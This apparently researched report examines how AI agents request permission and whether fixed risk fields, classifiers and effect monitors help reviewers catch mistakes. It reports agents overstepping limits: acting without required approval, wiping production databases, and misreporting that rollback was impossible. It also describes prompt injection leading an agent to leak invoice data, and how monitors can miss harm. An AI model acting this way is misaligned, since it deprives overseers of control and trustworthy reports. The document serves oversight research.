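# Structured risk disclosures in AI agents' permission requests

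## What an AI agent shows when it asks for permission

An AI agent carries out tasks by using software tools, not only by writing answers. It can edit files, run programs, search mailboxes and send messages on a person's behalf. Many agents stop before some of these actions, send a permission request, and wait for the person, called the reviewer, to allow or refuse. The request often shows only the action's name, some technical detail and a sentence in which the agent explains what the action does.

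Structured disclosure is a proposal to replace that free-text explanation with a fixed set of fields that cover the same risks in every request: whether anyone can undo the action (reversibility), how many files, records, accounts or people it affects (blast radius), what information it reads, changes or passes on (data touched), and who outside the user's own environment receives something (external recipient). The format is clearly appealing when the entries are right, but its value is harder to judge when the agent fills in the fields itself and is honestly mistaken about the risk.

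### From a tool call to a permission request

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the word "agent" for systems that combine a large language model with non-AI components to run external tools. The language model is trained to produce text and cannot open a file or send an email itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names a tool and gives its arguments, the values the tool needs, such as a command to run or a file path and new contents for the file. Ordinary software around the model reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call.

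The surrounding software also decides when to stop and ask. Anthropic publishes the rules for its coding agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, commands from a built-in read-only set (listing a directory, printing a file) run without interruption, while most other commands wait for approval. Users can add rules that always allow, always ask about or always block a given kind of call, and Claude Code enforces those rules whatever the model writes. In a separate auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the person's place, sorting them into acceptable and unacceptable.

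According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex, the company's coding agent, asks before it edits files outside its workspace or runs commands that need network access. It always asks before calling an app's tool that the tool's developer has marked as destructive. OpenAI's *Auto-review* also lists visits to a new website through the agent's browser among the actions that normally wait for a person's approval.

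According to Anthropic's developer guide for its agent software, the software requests permission by sending the tool's name and arguments to the developer's application, then pauses until it gets an answer, indefinitely if necessary. The developer decides how to show this information to the user. The prompt can be a simple yes-or-no question or something more detailed, which could include fixed disclosure fields.

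Agents do not always ask for permission when a user would expect them to. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their instructions. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. The format of a request can matter only when the agent makes one.

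### What the reviewer sees

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt from Claude Code. It is headed "Bash command" (Bash is a program for running typed commands) and shows the description "Run the test suite", the command npm test, and a notice that the command requires approval. The reviewer can accept once, accept and stop Claude Code from asking about that family of commands again, accept and switch to auto mode, or refuse.

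In Anthropic's list of tool inputs, the model fills in a Bash call's command, description and time limit. A call that edits a file instead contains the file's path, the old text and the new text. The reviewer of an edit can therefore look at the change itself, while the reviewer of a command may rely heavily on the model's description. Codex also instructs its model to give a one-sentence justification when a command needs wider permissions.

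The command in a permission request is exactly what will run, though it may be hard to understand, and the sentence describing it may be false. A reviewer can also understand a command without knowing everything it will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's developers have registered under the name "test". If that script also wipes a database, the reviewer can't tell from either the command or the description "Run the test suite".

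There is some evidence of how much reviewers rely on each part of a request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 31.8% said they check the file named in a request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or the title. These answers are self-reported and come from volunteers who work in software. An office worker who has never typed a command would probably rely less on the technical part and more on the prose.

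### How an honest explanation goes wrong

A mistaken assessment is a sincere but false statement by the agent about an action's risk. "Sincere" here means that the agent isn't trying to mislead the reviewer and that its statement fits the information the model was working from. The term implies nothing about an inner life. A mistaken assessment differs from deception and from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow. Research on agent security tends to group some of these problems together. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that ten of them guard against an agent that is "benign, but fallible", a class that covers both prompt injection and hallucination (fluent but false text). A remedy for hallucination need not work against prompt injection, since an attacker who controls the agent's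 sentence can presumably also control the fields of a structured disclosure.

An agent's permission request can be sincere but wrong, most simply because the agent hasn't checked what it is describing. Its information about a folder is limited to what earlier tool calls have returned. If it has opened one file, it may describe the folder as though it contained nothing else, without distinguishing what it checked from what it assumed. Misreadings are harder to catch. The agent looks at the right material but draws the wrong conclusion, for instance by mistaking an old copy for the current one or interpreting "send" as "give access to".

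The model may also describe a command's side effects wrongly, even after reading all the information it has. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists several commands with easily missed side effects, each covered by a special rule that forces a prompt. Moving into another directory and running the version-control program git there can set off hooks, small programs stored in that directory. On Windows, a command that merely mentions a file on a network machine can send the user's login credentials to that machine. A model that described the first as "checks the project's status" or the second as "reads a file" would accurately describe what such commands normally do but leave out the only part that needed review.

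Mistakes of these kinds matter most when the action is hard to undo or sends something out. OpenAI uses the term "overeagerness" for agents going too far without being attacked, and its tests for this cover unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations. In those tests, which used artificial cases, OpenAI's automatic reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and so let through roughly one in ten. The figure covers the actions, not the sentences that accompany them, but a false reassurance would do the most harm with actions like these.

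In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of respondents expressed doubt about the actions that agents claimed to be taking. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something other than what they expected. Neither finding shows how often an agent's explanation is false, because the doubt may come from a few memorable episodes and the interviewee may have misunderstood an accurate request.

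Michael and Roesner documented a clearer case, although the false statement was in the product's own text, not written by a model. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, asked for permission to delete files in a folder, with a warning that led them to expect the permission to end when the user began a new task. Instead, the old task kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened that task. They found no way to withdraw it permanently except through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. People who knew the product had written the warning in advance, yet anyone who relied on it took on a longer-lasting risk than they had agreed to.

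### An invented example: the accountant

The following case is invented. A user who runs a small firm tells an agent to send the firm's outside accountant a summary of the year's accounts. The agent finds a folder called "Accounts summary", opens the first file, sees a page of totals, and concludes that sharing the folder will do the job. Because the action reaches someone outside the firm, the software stops and shows this request:

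An AI agent that wants to share a folder might show the user the folder's name, "Accounts summary", and the accountant's email address as the recipient. It might also include the explanation "This shares the summary and can be undone" and ask the user to allow or refuse.

The folder holds 214 files, 12 of which are payroll records. The agent wrote that the action can be undone because the user can withdraw the accountant's access at any time, but nobody can recall copies that the accountant has already downloaded.

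This example involves all three sources of error. The agent never listed the folder's contents. It misread the instruction, since the user had asked it to send one document and had not mentioned sharing a folder. It also assumed that the tool's undo function would reverse the consequences of sharing, when the function only removes access from that moment on. No one lied, and the accountant may be entirely trustworthy, but the firm has still disclosed its employees' pay to someone who didn't need it.

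Now suppose that the software replaces the explanation with four fixed fields. The tool, the folder and the address stay as they were, and the same agent, with the same beliefs, fills in the fields:

| Field | Entry written by the agent |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can be undone |
| Blast radius | One file |
| Data touched | Summary totals |
| External recipient | The accountant |

This version is quicker to scan than the sentence, and a user who has seen many such requests would know where to look, but it is no more accurate. Three of the four entries are false or badly incomplete, and the fourth repeats what the email address already showed. Each entry is a declared value, meaning that the agent wrote it and no software checked it against the folder.

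The fields differ from the sentence in one respect. The sentence gave no number of files and left the reviewer to suppose that "the summary" was one document, whereas in the field the agent states "one file", which is false and can be checked. A user who remembers that the folder is full of spreadsheets may notice the error, but one who doesn't may trust the figure because its precision makes it look like the result of counting.

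### Two claims about the same fields

That difference can support either of two predictions. The first is that fixed fields make mistaken assessments easier to spot. The agent has to address reversibility even when it would otherwise have left it out, the reviewer can compare each entry with what they know, and an odd entry stands out against the many ordinary ones before it. Salerno and colleagues make a similar recommendation for reversibility, one of the four fields. Because their interviewees cared whether they could recover from an action, the researchers propose that requests show whether and how a user can roll it back, with stronger warnings or a further confirmation where recovery is difficult.

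The second prediction is that the fields make the same mistakes more convincing, because a filled-in form looks like the result of a check. Reviewers may trust "One file" as they would a measurement, and may stop reading the folder's name because the form seems to have covered it. The danger is overreliance, which means accepting a system's statement when it is wrong. Salerno and colleagues also warn that showing more does not always make oversight easier, because their participants gave up on logs and records of the agent's reasoning when short of time or overloaded. Four short fields are far less to read than a log, so the warning applies to them only in part.

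Each prediction could hold for different people. The owner who set up the folder might catch the error that a new assistant would approve, and averaging their results would hide the difference.

A direct test would show reviewers the same actions with the same mistaken assessments, half of them in prose and half in fields. It would measure the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that reviewers allow, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless, wanted requests that they allow. Both rates are needed because a format that scared reviewers into refusing everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero but would be useless. The test also has to include mistaken assessments. If every field were correct, it would measure the value of correct information, and reviewers could do well simply by believing the fields.

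Few studies have that exact design, so other evidence is also needed. Usage records and surveys help show how much attention people give to requests, which matters because people who do not read them cannot benefit from better fields. Inspecting current products and protocols can establish who writes the entries and whether anything checks them. Theory can identify the conditions under which a form would expose or conceal an error, but not how often those conditions occur. Experiments on agent approvals come closest to the question. Experiments on explanations address one part of it, which is whether the form of a statement changes trust in a system that is sometimes wrong.

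Research on security warnings and product labels is older and more extensive. It is relevant to habituation, the loss of attention to a message after seeing it many times, and to whether people use standard fields at all. The comparison is imperfect because a browser usually bases its warning about a website on a software check of that site, whereas in the accountant's case the party asking for permission also wrote the risk statement. A privacy label is closer to the accountant's case because the app's developer fills it in. But the developer does this once for everyone, while an agent would fill in its fields afresh for each action, often with only the reviewer there to notice a mistake.

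## Records and surveys of how people answer agents' requests

Companies record how users of their products answer agents' requests, and researchers have surveyed developers about their habits. Almost all of this evidence concerns coding agents.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, which outline the work it proposes to do. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve individual requests by reflex. The March approval figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), was 93%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts or the period behind either approval figure, so the rise could reflect growing inattention, better models or a different mix of users.

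An approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careless. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99% of requests. Someone who approves everything without reading has an approval rate only one percentage point higher, but approves all 10 harmful requests.

OpenAI's records suggest that real requests are about this lopsided. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed approval, and the company's automatic reviewer allowed 713, or 99%. The same reviewer stopped about nine in ten overeager actions in OpenAI's artificial tests, so a reviewer can be reasonably vigilant and still approve nearly all requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8%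 of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, as classified by Claude. The sample includes calls that needed no permission, so the share among permission requests is probably higher.

The 39% figure for plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many rejections may be ordinary requests for another draft. In Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the option for declining a plan is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. Still, users do push back on an agent's prose when it concerns the direction of the work, which weakens the idea that prose itself makes people stop reading. How often requests come and how important they seem may matter as much as their layout.

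Usage records could reveal the unsafe approval rate only if someone had marked which requests were dangerous. In a controlled test, researchers can mark them in advance, as Anthropic did in its test with 1,053 paid testers.

### Requests that people switch off

Many users avoid permission requests by writing allow-rules. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written such a rule for Bash commands, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever script it receives. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Because a Python script can delete or upload files, a rule that allows Python permits nearly everything.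 A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

The habit occurs in more than one product. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex with its safeguards disabled.

Allow-rules also distort the approval rate, because people who have pre-approved their routine commands contribute fewer prompts to it than people who haven't.

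Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic found in its February 2026 records that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of Claude's turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic infers that experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise code edits, which a developer can usually reverse. It would not have helped the firm in the accountant example once the accountant had downloaded the files. Permission requests therefore matter most for actions that are hard to undo or that reach outsiders.

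### What developers say they look for

Logs record whether a person clicked "allow" but not whether they read the request. Researchers can ask about this in surveys, but people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Of the 107 developers who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Yet 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect that the true share is higher.

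Most respondents (76.6%) check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. More than half would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or administrator-level control of the machine (56.1%). Although 69.2% are less likely to allow deletion than other actions, only 23.4% would always refuse it.

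These answers fit the proposed fields fairly well. People care about which data an action touches, and 81.3% are more willing to approve an action with clear limits on its scope, which is close to the blast radius field. But a firm rule, such as never releasing sensitive data, only works if the reviewer knows that it applies. The owner in the accountant example might well be among the majority who hold that rule, and would still have approved a request whose data field read "Summary totals".

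Salerno and colleagues advise that a request show how a user can roll an action back, not only whether they can. "Can be undone" gives the reviewer little to examine, whereas "Can be undone by withdrawing the accountant's access" might prompt them to realize that copies would remain. The researchers did not test this advice.

Developers also check for things the four fields don't cover. In the same survey, 67.3% of respondents said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't match the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar concern when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Asked why they interrupt agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A form could describe an action's risks accurately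 and still leave reviewers to work out whether the action was what they had asked for.

Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions. They listed seven types of action, including reading secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services, and asked how often respondents approved each one without close review. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

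Of the respondents who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of incidents and their approval of requests. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

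The researchers acknowledge limits to these results. Respondents described their own habits at a single point in time, so the survey can't show cause and effect. The measure counts anyone who often approves even one type of action without careful review, which can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low in risk. The survey also didn't ask about allow-rules. It is good evidence that people who worry about risk don't reliably pay attention when approving actions, but much weaker evidence that any particular approval was a mistake.

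Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed in a file) less often approved four sensitive types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to personal data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it may equally be that careful people inspect diffs. If they are right, the finding favours fields that software derives from the action rather than from the agent's account, because software produces a diff by comparing two versions of a file. They leave for later work the hypothesis that previewing an action's effects improves people's decisions and not only their confidence.

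### When another model answers first

Anthropic used its approval figures to argue that people should no longer have to answer most requests. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier answers requests instead of the user. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending the change beyond programmers. According to its current documentation, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan start in auto mode, with exceptions such as organisations under its health-privacy configuration.

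Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has moved in the same direction by making automatic review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade each for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity.

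The comparison favours automatic review, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions falls without any gain in safety. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions. It also sells the product it was assessing, and the same article promotes a productivity gain of about 25% among business customers who adopted auto mode.

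Anthropic was more reserved in its March article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and Anthropic called switching to auto mode from careful manual approval "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The classifier's design is relevant to how far people should trust an agent's explanation. Anthropic removes Claude's messages and its descriptions of tool calls from the classifier's input so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. When Anthropic left in Claude's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. That test added both at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the messages, and it involved a model, not a person. Even so, Anthropic withholds from its automatic reviewer the kind of explanation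 that a human reviewer sees.

Since the default changed, far fewer requests reach a person. In the OpenAI sample, automatic review interrupted the user three times, while manual approval would have done so 720 times. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It still asks about reads from network locations, tools whose developers require a person's answer, and anything the user has told it to ask about.

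The requests that follow a block are riskier on average, though most are probably still harmless. Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in its employees' real use. Suppose that one in 1,000 actions is harmful and that the classifier catches 83% of those, as it did with the overeager actions. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 8 harmful ones and 40 harmless ones, so about one in six blocked actions would be harmful. Claude often finds another route after a block, so the share of harmful actions among the requests that reach a person could differ.

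Unlike someone clicking through their fortieth prompt of the day, a person who answers one of these requests may have been away while the agent worked, and the request may be their main source of information about what it wants to do. A false "One file" disclosure could then do more damage, because the reviewer knows less that would contradict it. The reviewer also has a reason to say yes, since approving the action in Claude Code restarts auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. This explanation encourages people to treat a block as a false alarm.

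Rare requests may hold attention better than constant ones, but they also give people less practice. Wu and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's old observation, from her study of industrial automation, that people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. Someone who sees three requests a month also has few ordinary ones to compare an odd one with.

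## The four fields and how their values are obtained

All four of the agent's entries in the accountant example were declared values. Software could have listed the folder's contents and entered 214 instead of "One file". That would be a computed value because it comes from the folder itself. A declared value can still be right, and a computed value can mislead if the software counts the wrong thing.

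Every field also needs to allow "unknown" as a value. Otherwise the model or program that fills in the form has to guess, and the reviewer can't tell a guess from a result.

### Reversibility

An undo command does not by itself make an action reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever made the change can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

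Their scale has five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. "Compensable" means that a known further step gives an acceptable substitute at a limited cost, while "hard to recover" means that recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. These classes would serve as the permitted values, with "unknown" as a sixth. Their software treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. That is a safe rule for deciding when to stop, but a reviewer would see "irreversible" when the answer is actually unknown. The entry should also give the undo route and its deadline, such as "restore from the recycle bin within 30 days".

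The right value for a sent message depends on its content. A second message can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a salary to a stranger. The delete and recall functions in mail programs suggest "can be undone", but that value can be misleading. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate ordinary apps, is more lenient and counts a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it.

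Relying on an untested backup when deleting data is also risky. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same volume and were deleted too. The company had to restore a three-month-old copy and rebuild later bookings from payment records and emails. When its founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused the error, but software could have checked where the backups were stored before the deletion.

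Agents can also wrongly report that an action can't be undone. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database in July 2025 and then said rollback was impossible, although a restore worked. An owner who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

The best check is to restore the backup into a scratch copy before the deletion and compare it with the original. Even then, undoing an action can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested small files that someone else had edited after the agent, and restoring the saved version erased the later edit in all eight cases. A merge that compared both versions with their common starting point kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases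 deliberately, so the results don't show how often an undo erases later edits.

Software can also search for an undo route. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person first records which tools reverse which others and gives each link a confidence weight w between 0 and 1. Before a call runs, the software works backwards to find a candidate route and scores each step. A direct inverse scores w, a compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The route's score is its lowest step score, and the software refuses the call if it finds no route or the score is below 0.80.

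Kang and colleagues describe the route as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will work. In simulated customer service, the gate improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area, and stronger models often did worse with it. Those scores don't measure prevented harm. The system is also only partly computed, because the software searches links that a person wrote. A field based on this system should therefore read "possible route: cancel the booking, with a fee", not "can be undone".

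### Blast radius

An entry for blast radius, or how much an action affects, needs a unit. In the PocketOS case, "one" was the correct number of calls and of volumes, but it did not count the customers whose bookings disappeared. The permitted values should be a count with its unit ("214 files"), a minimum where counting stopped early ("at least 214 files"), and "unknown".

An email to one address appears to have a blast radius of one person, but the address may belong to a mailing list with 300 members. Software can look up the members of a list run by the user's own organisation, but for a list run by someone else, it can accurately enter only "at least one".

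For actions on running systems, the count should include things the action reaches indirectly. *Software World Models* (2026) defines a "blast set" as the components whose execution state changes as a result of an action. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which concerns agents that repair online services, calculates a risk score:

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum runs over every service s within three dependency links of the one the agent wants to change. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that action a will degrade it. The cutoff is three links because effects further away made up less than 2% of the damage in a pilot study.

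Suppose an action puts two services at risk. One has a traffic weight of 0.9 and a 10% chance of trouble, and the other a weight of 0.2 and a 50% chance. The score is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. Software can use this score to rank possible repairs, but a reviewer would learn more from the names of the two services.

Blast radius should also stay separate from reversibility. Anthropic's severity scale for flagged sessions runs from a fully reversible action on local files to irreversible harm across a whole company. A middle score on such a scale could mean either widespread damage that is easy to undo or a small permanent loss.

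### Data touched

This field should state what kind of information the action involves and whether the action reads, changes, deletes or shares it. The kinds might come from a short fixed list, ranging from public and internal information to personal data and secrets such as passwords. The field also needs "none" and "unknown" as options. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a second model grades "data exposure" from none to critical, with no option for "unknown". A reviewer who sees a grade like "high" learns how worried to be but not what data is involved.

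Sharing a folder with an accountant changes a permission setting but reads no file, so software that records only reads and writes would enter "none". If the owner later withdraws access, the settings page again shows no outsiders, although the accountant may already have downloaded everything. The entry should therefore treat everything the recipient will be able to open as passed on. Access logs may later show that the recipient opened only two files, but the reviewer has to decide before those logs exist.

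Software can search files for patterns such as card numbers and private keys, or read labels that an organisation has attached. It can also track what the agent has read. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard treats any tool that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data in that session, unless every destination is on an approved list.

The guard was tested by replaying recorded runs to see where it would have stopped. It caught the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where one could be identified, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes caught 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating a web page visit as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data.

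### External recipient

A recipient is external if it is outside the user's own environment. Someone has to decide where that environment ends, since a firm's cloud storage usually runs on another company's computers. The field should allow "none", a named recipient, "anyone" for public places, and "unknown".

A programmer's agent might push (upload) code to a repository, a shared store of code and its history, under the company's own account. If the repository is public, the right entry is "anyone", even though "none" seems obvious because the company owns the repository. Anthropic now has auto mode's classifier check whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted before the push runs.

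This kind of lookup is exact as long as the hosting service returns correct data. It shows who can read the repository now, but not whether the code contains a password or whether the owner will later make the repository public. An email address is harder to assess because software can detect that it is outside the firm, but not who reads the mailbox.

### Four sources for an entry

Having the acting model fill in the fields takes the least extra work. It already has the conversation and the plan, and it can produce an entry for a tool that nobody has catalogued. However, the misreading that leads it to a bad action also shapes its description of that action, which is why three of the accountant entries were wrong together. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a related problem in agents' estimates of their own success. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted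 a 77% success rate after finishing its work, when the actual rate was 22%. Success and risk are different quantities, but similar optimism about risk would make the entries too mild.

OpenHands, one of eleven coding agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines, asks the acting model to rate each action low, medium, high or unknown. Fixed rules also check for patterns such as catastrophic deletion. The software uses the most severe rating, so a model's mistaken "low" can't cancel a warning from the rules. If one of the checks breaks, the software counts its result as high.

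The tool's developer can describe effects that the call's arguments don't reveal. But the developer writes one description to cover every call, and can't know which folder a particular user will share. Many developers write nothing useful. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that only 12.9% of 98,291 publicly listed tools had an applicable label on destructiveness.

Even careful labels can be disputed. Sufi reviewed 148 of his and Waghmare's reversibility ratings and agreed with only 75. When he disagreed, he usually preferred a stricter class. He approved most of his ratings in batches that an AI had proposed, so the disagreement isn't an error rate, but it shows how much room the definitions leave for interpretation. One label failed a test because the documented way to undo a git commit (a saved set of changes) restored the files but lost the record of a merge in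 progress.

A second model can assess an action independently of the acting model's plan, and it can make judgments that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether a spreadsheet looks confidential. But it is limited to the information it receives, so if it sees only the agent's description of the action, it may repeat the agent's mistakes and make them sound more official.

Software that inspects the action itself uses several methods:

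| Method | What it can establish | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing the arguments | The file, address or amount named in the call | What a script or program does once it starts |
| Diff | The exact text that changes | Effects outside the compared files |
| Dry run | What the tool reports it would do | Effects that its developer left out of the preview |
| Count | How many files or records match | Anything added after the count |
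| Destination lookup | Whether a place is public or outside the firm | Who actually reads what arrives there |
| Trial run in a snapshot | Changes to files and attempted connections | Effects on remote services |
| Recorded data history | Which sources a file came from | Steps missing from the record |

Parsing is quick but can fail on complicated commands. *CARE* (2026) tested software that analyses commands before they run, and the parser couldn't read 11% of the dangerous Bash commands. Even a correct parse may not show which files a command will change. One coding agent described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) has a shell tool that doesn't track the files a command touches, so the tool's instructions recommend running `git status` afterwards. Anthropic runs this check before git commands that could discard unsaved work and gives the result to its classifier.

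### Caper: running the command first

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper to address the problem that identical commands can have different effects. Their example is `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. In one project, the "clean" step deletes only those files, but in another it also deletes the source code and its history.

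Caper works on commands that an agent types into a shell. Before each one runs, it takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the project. It then runs the command there with the network disabled, records the system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system), and holds back the output.

The raw record is too long to be useful, so Caper reduces it to an effects report. The report keeps lasting file changes, attempted network connections and visible output, and records which process caused each one and what that process had read beforehand. For small text files it includes a diff. It also lists reads of protected data, such as password files, without copying the secrets, and gives how much of the activity it covers. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.

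A separate model receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the changed state and releases the output, so the command runs only once. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on SABER, a set of 682 development tasks, each with a specific possible harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems and 19.7% with no approval. The researchers had corrected errors in SABER's scoring, and these corrections might have favoured Caper. However, Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the best competitor.

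Their other test, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper's rate of harm was 7.8%, against 35.3% to 94.1% for the other systems, and it blocked only one of the harmless twins. The researchers also varied what the approving model received:

| Information given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
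|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Giving the approving model either predicted or observed effects prevented most of the harm, with a gap of only four tasks between the two. The main difference was in false alarms. Predictions left the approving model with enough doubt that it refused most harmless commands, including every one that used a compiled program whose code the predicting model couldn't read. That many false alarms would soon make a warning field easy for a person to ignore.

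Removing the diffs also worsened results, because an overwritten file then showed up only as a change in file size. A field that reads "one file changed" has the same weakness. Observed effects did not make up for a weaker approving model. They cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm stayed high, at 25.5% without them and 33.3% with them.

Caper's rollback can't retrieve anything that has left the container, so the network stays off and Caper can't try out a folder share or an email. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs, or detect that it is running in a test. Each system ran each task only once, and the researchers built YoloFS-Ext themselves around the kind of hidden file damage that Caper is good at finding. Only models read the reports, so the results don't show how well people would use them.

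### The Ledger's monitor: tracing where data came from

A trial run of a single command can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself shows the problem.

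Their Cumulative Consent Ledger combines an approval screen, which they tested with 80 people, and a monitor that supplies its facts. The monitor records the agent's actual calls and their effects and ignores the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor gives the file the recorded ancestry of every input:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources behind a file. The rule is deliberately cautious because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. Knowing a file's sources isn't enough to decide the auditor case, since a legitimate table of totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to check whether the way the file was made complies with the user's restriction.

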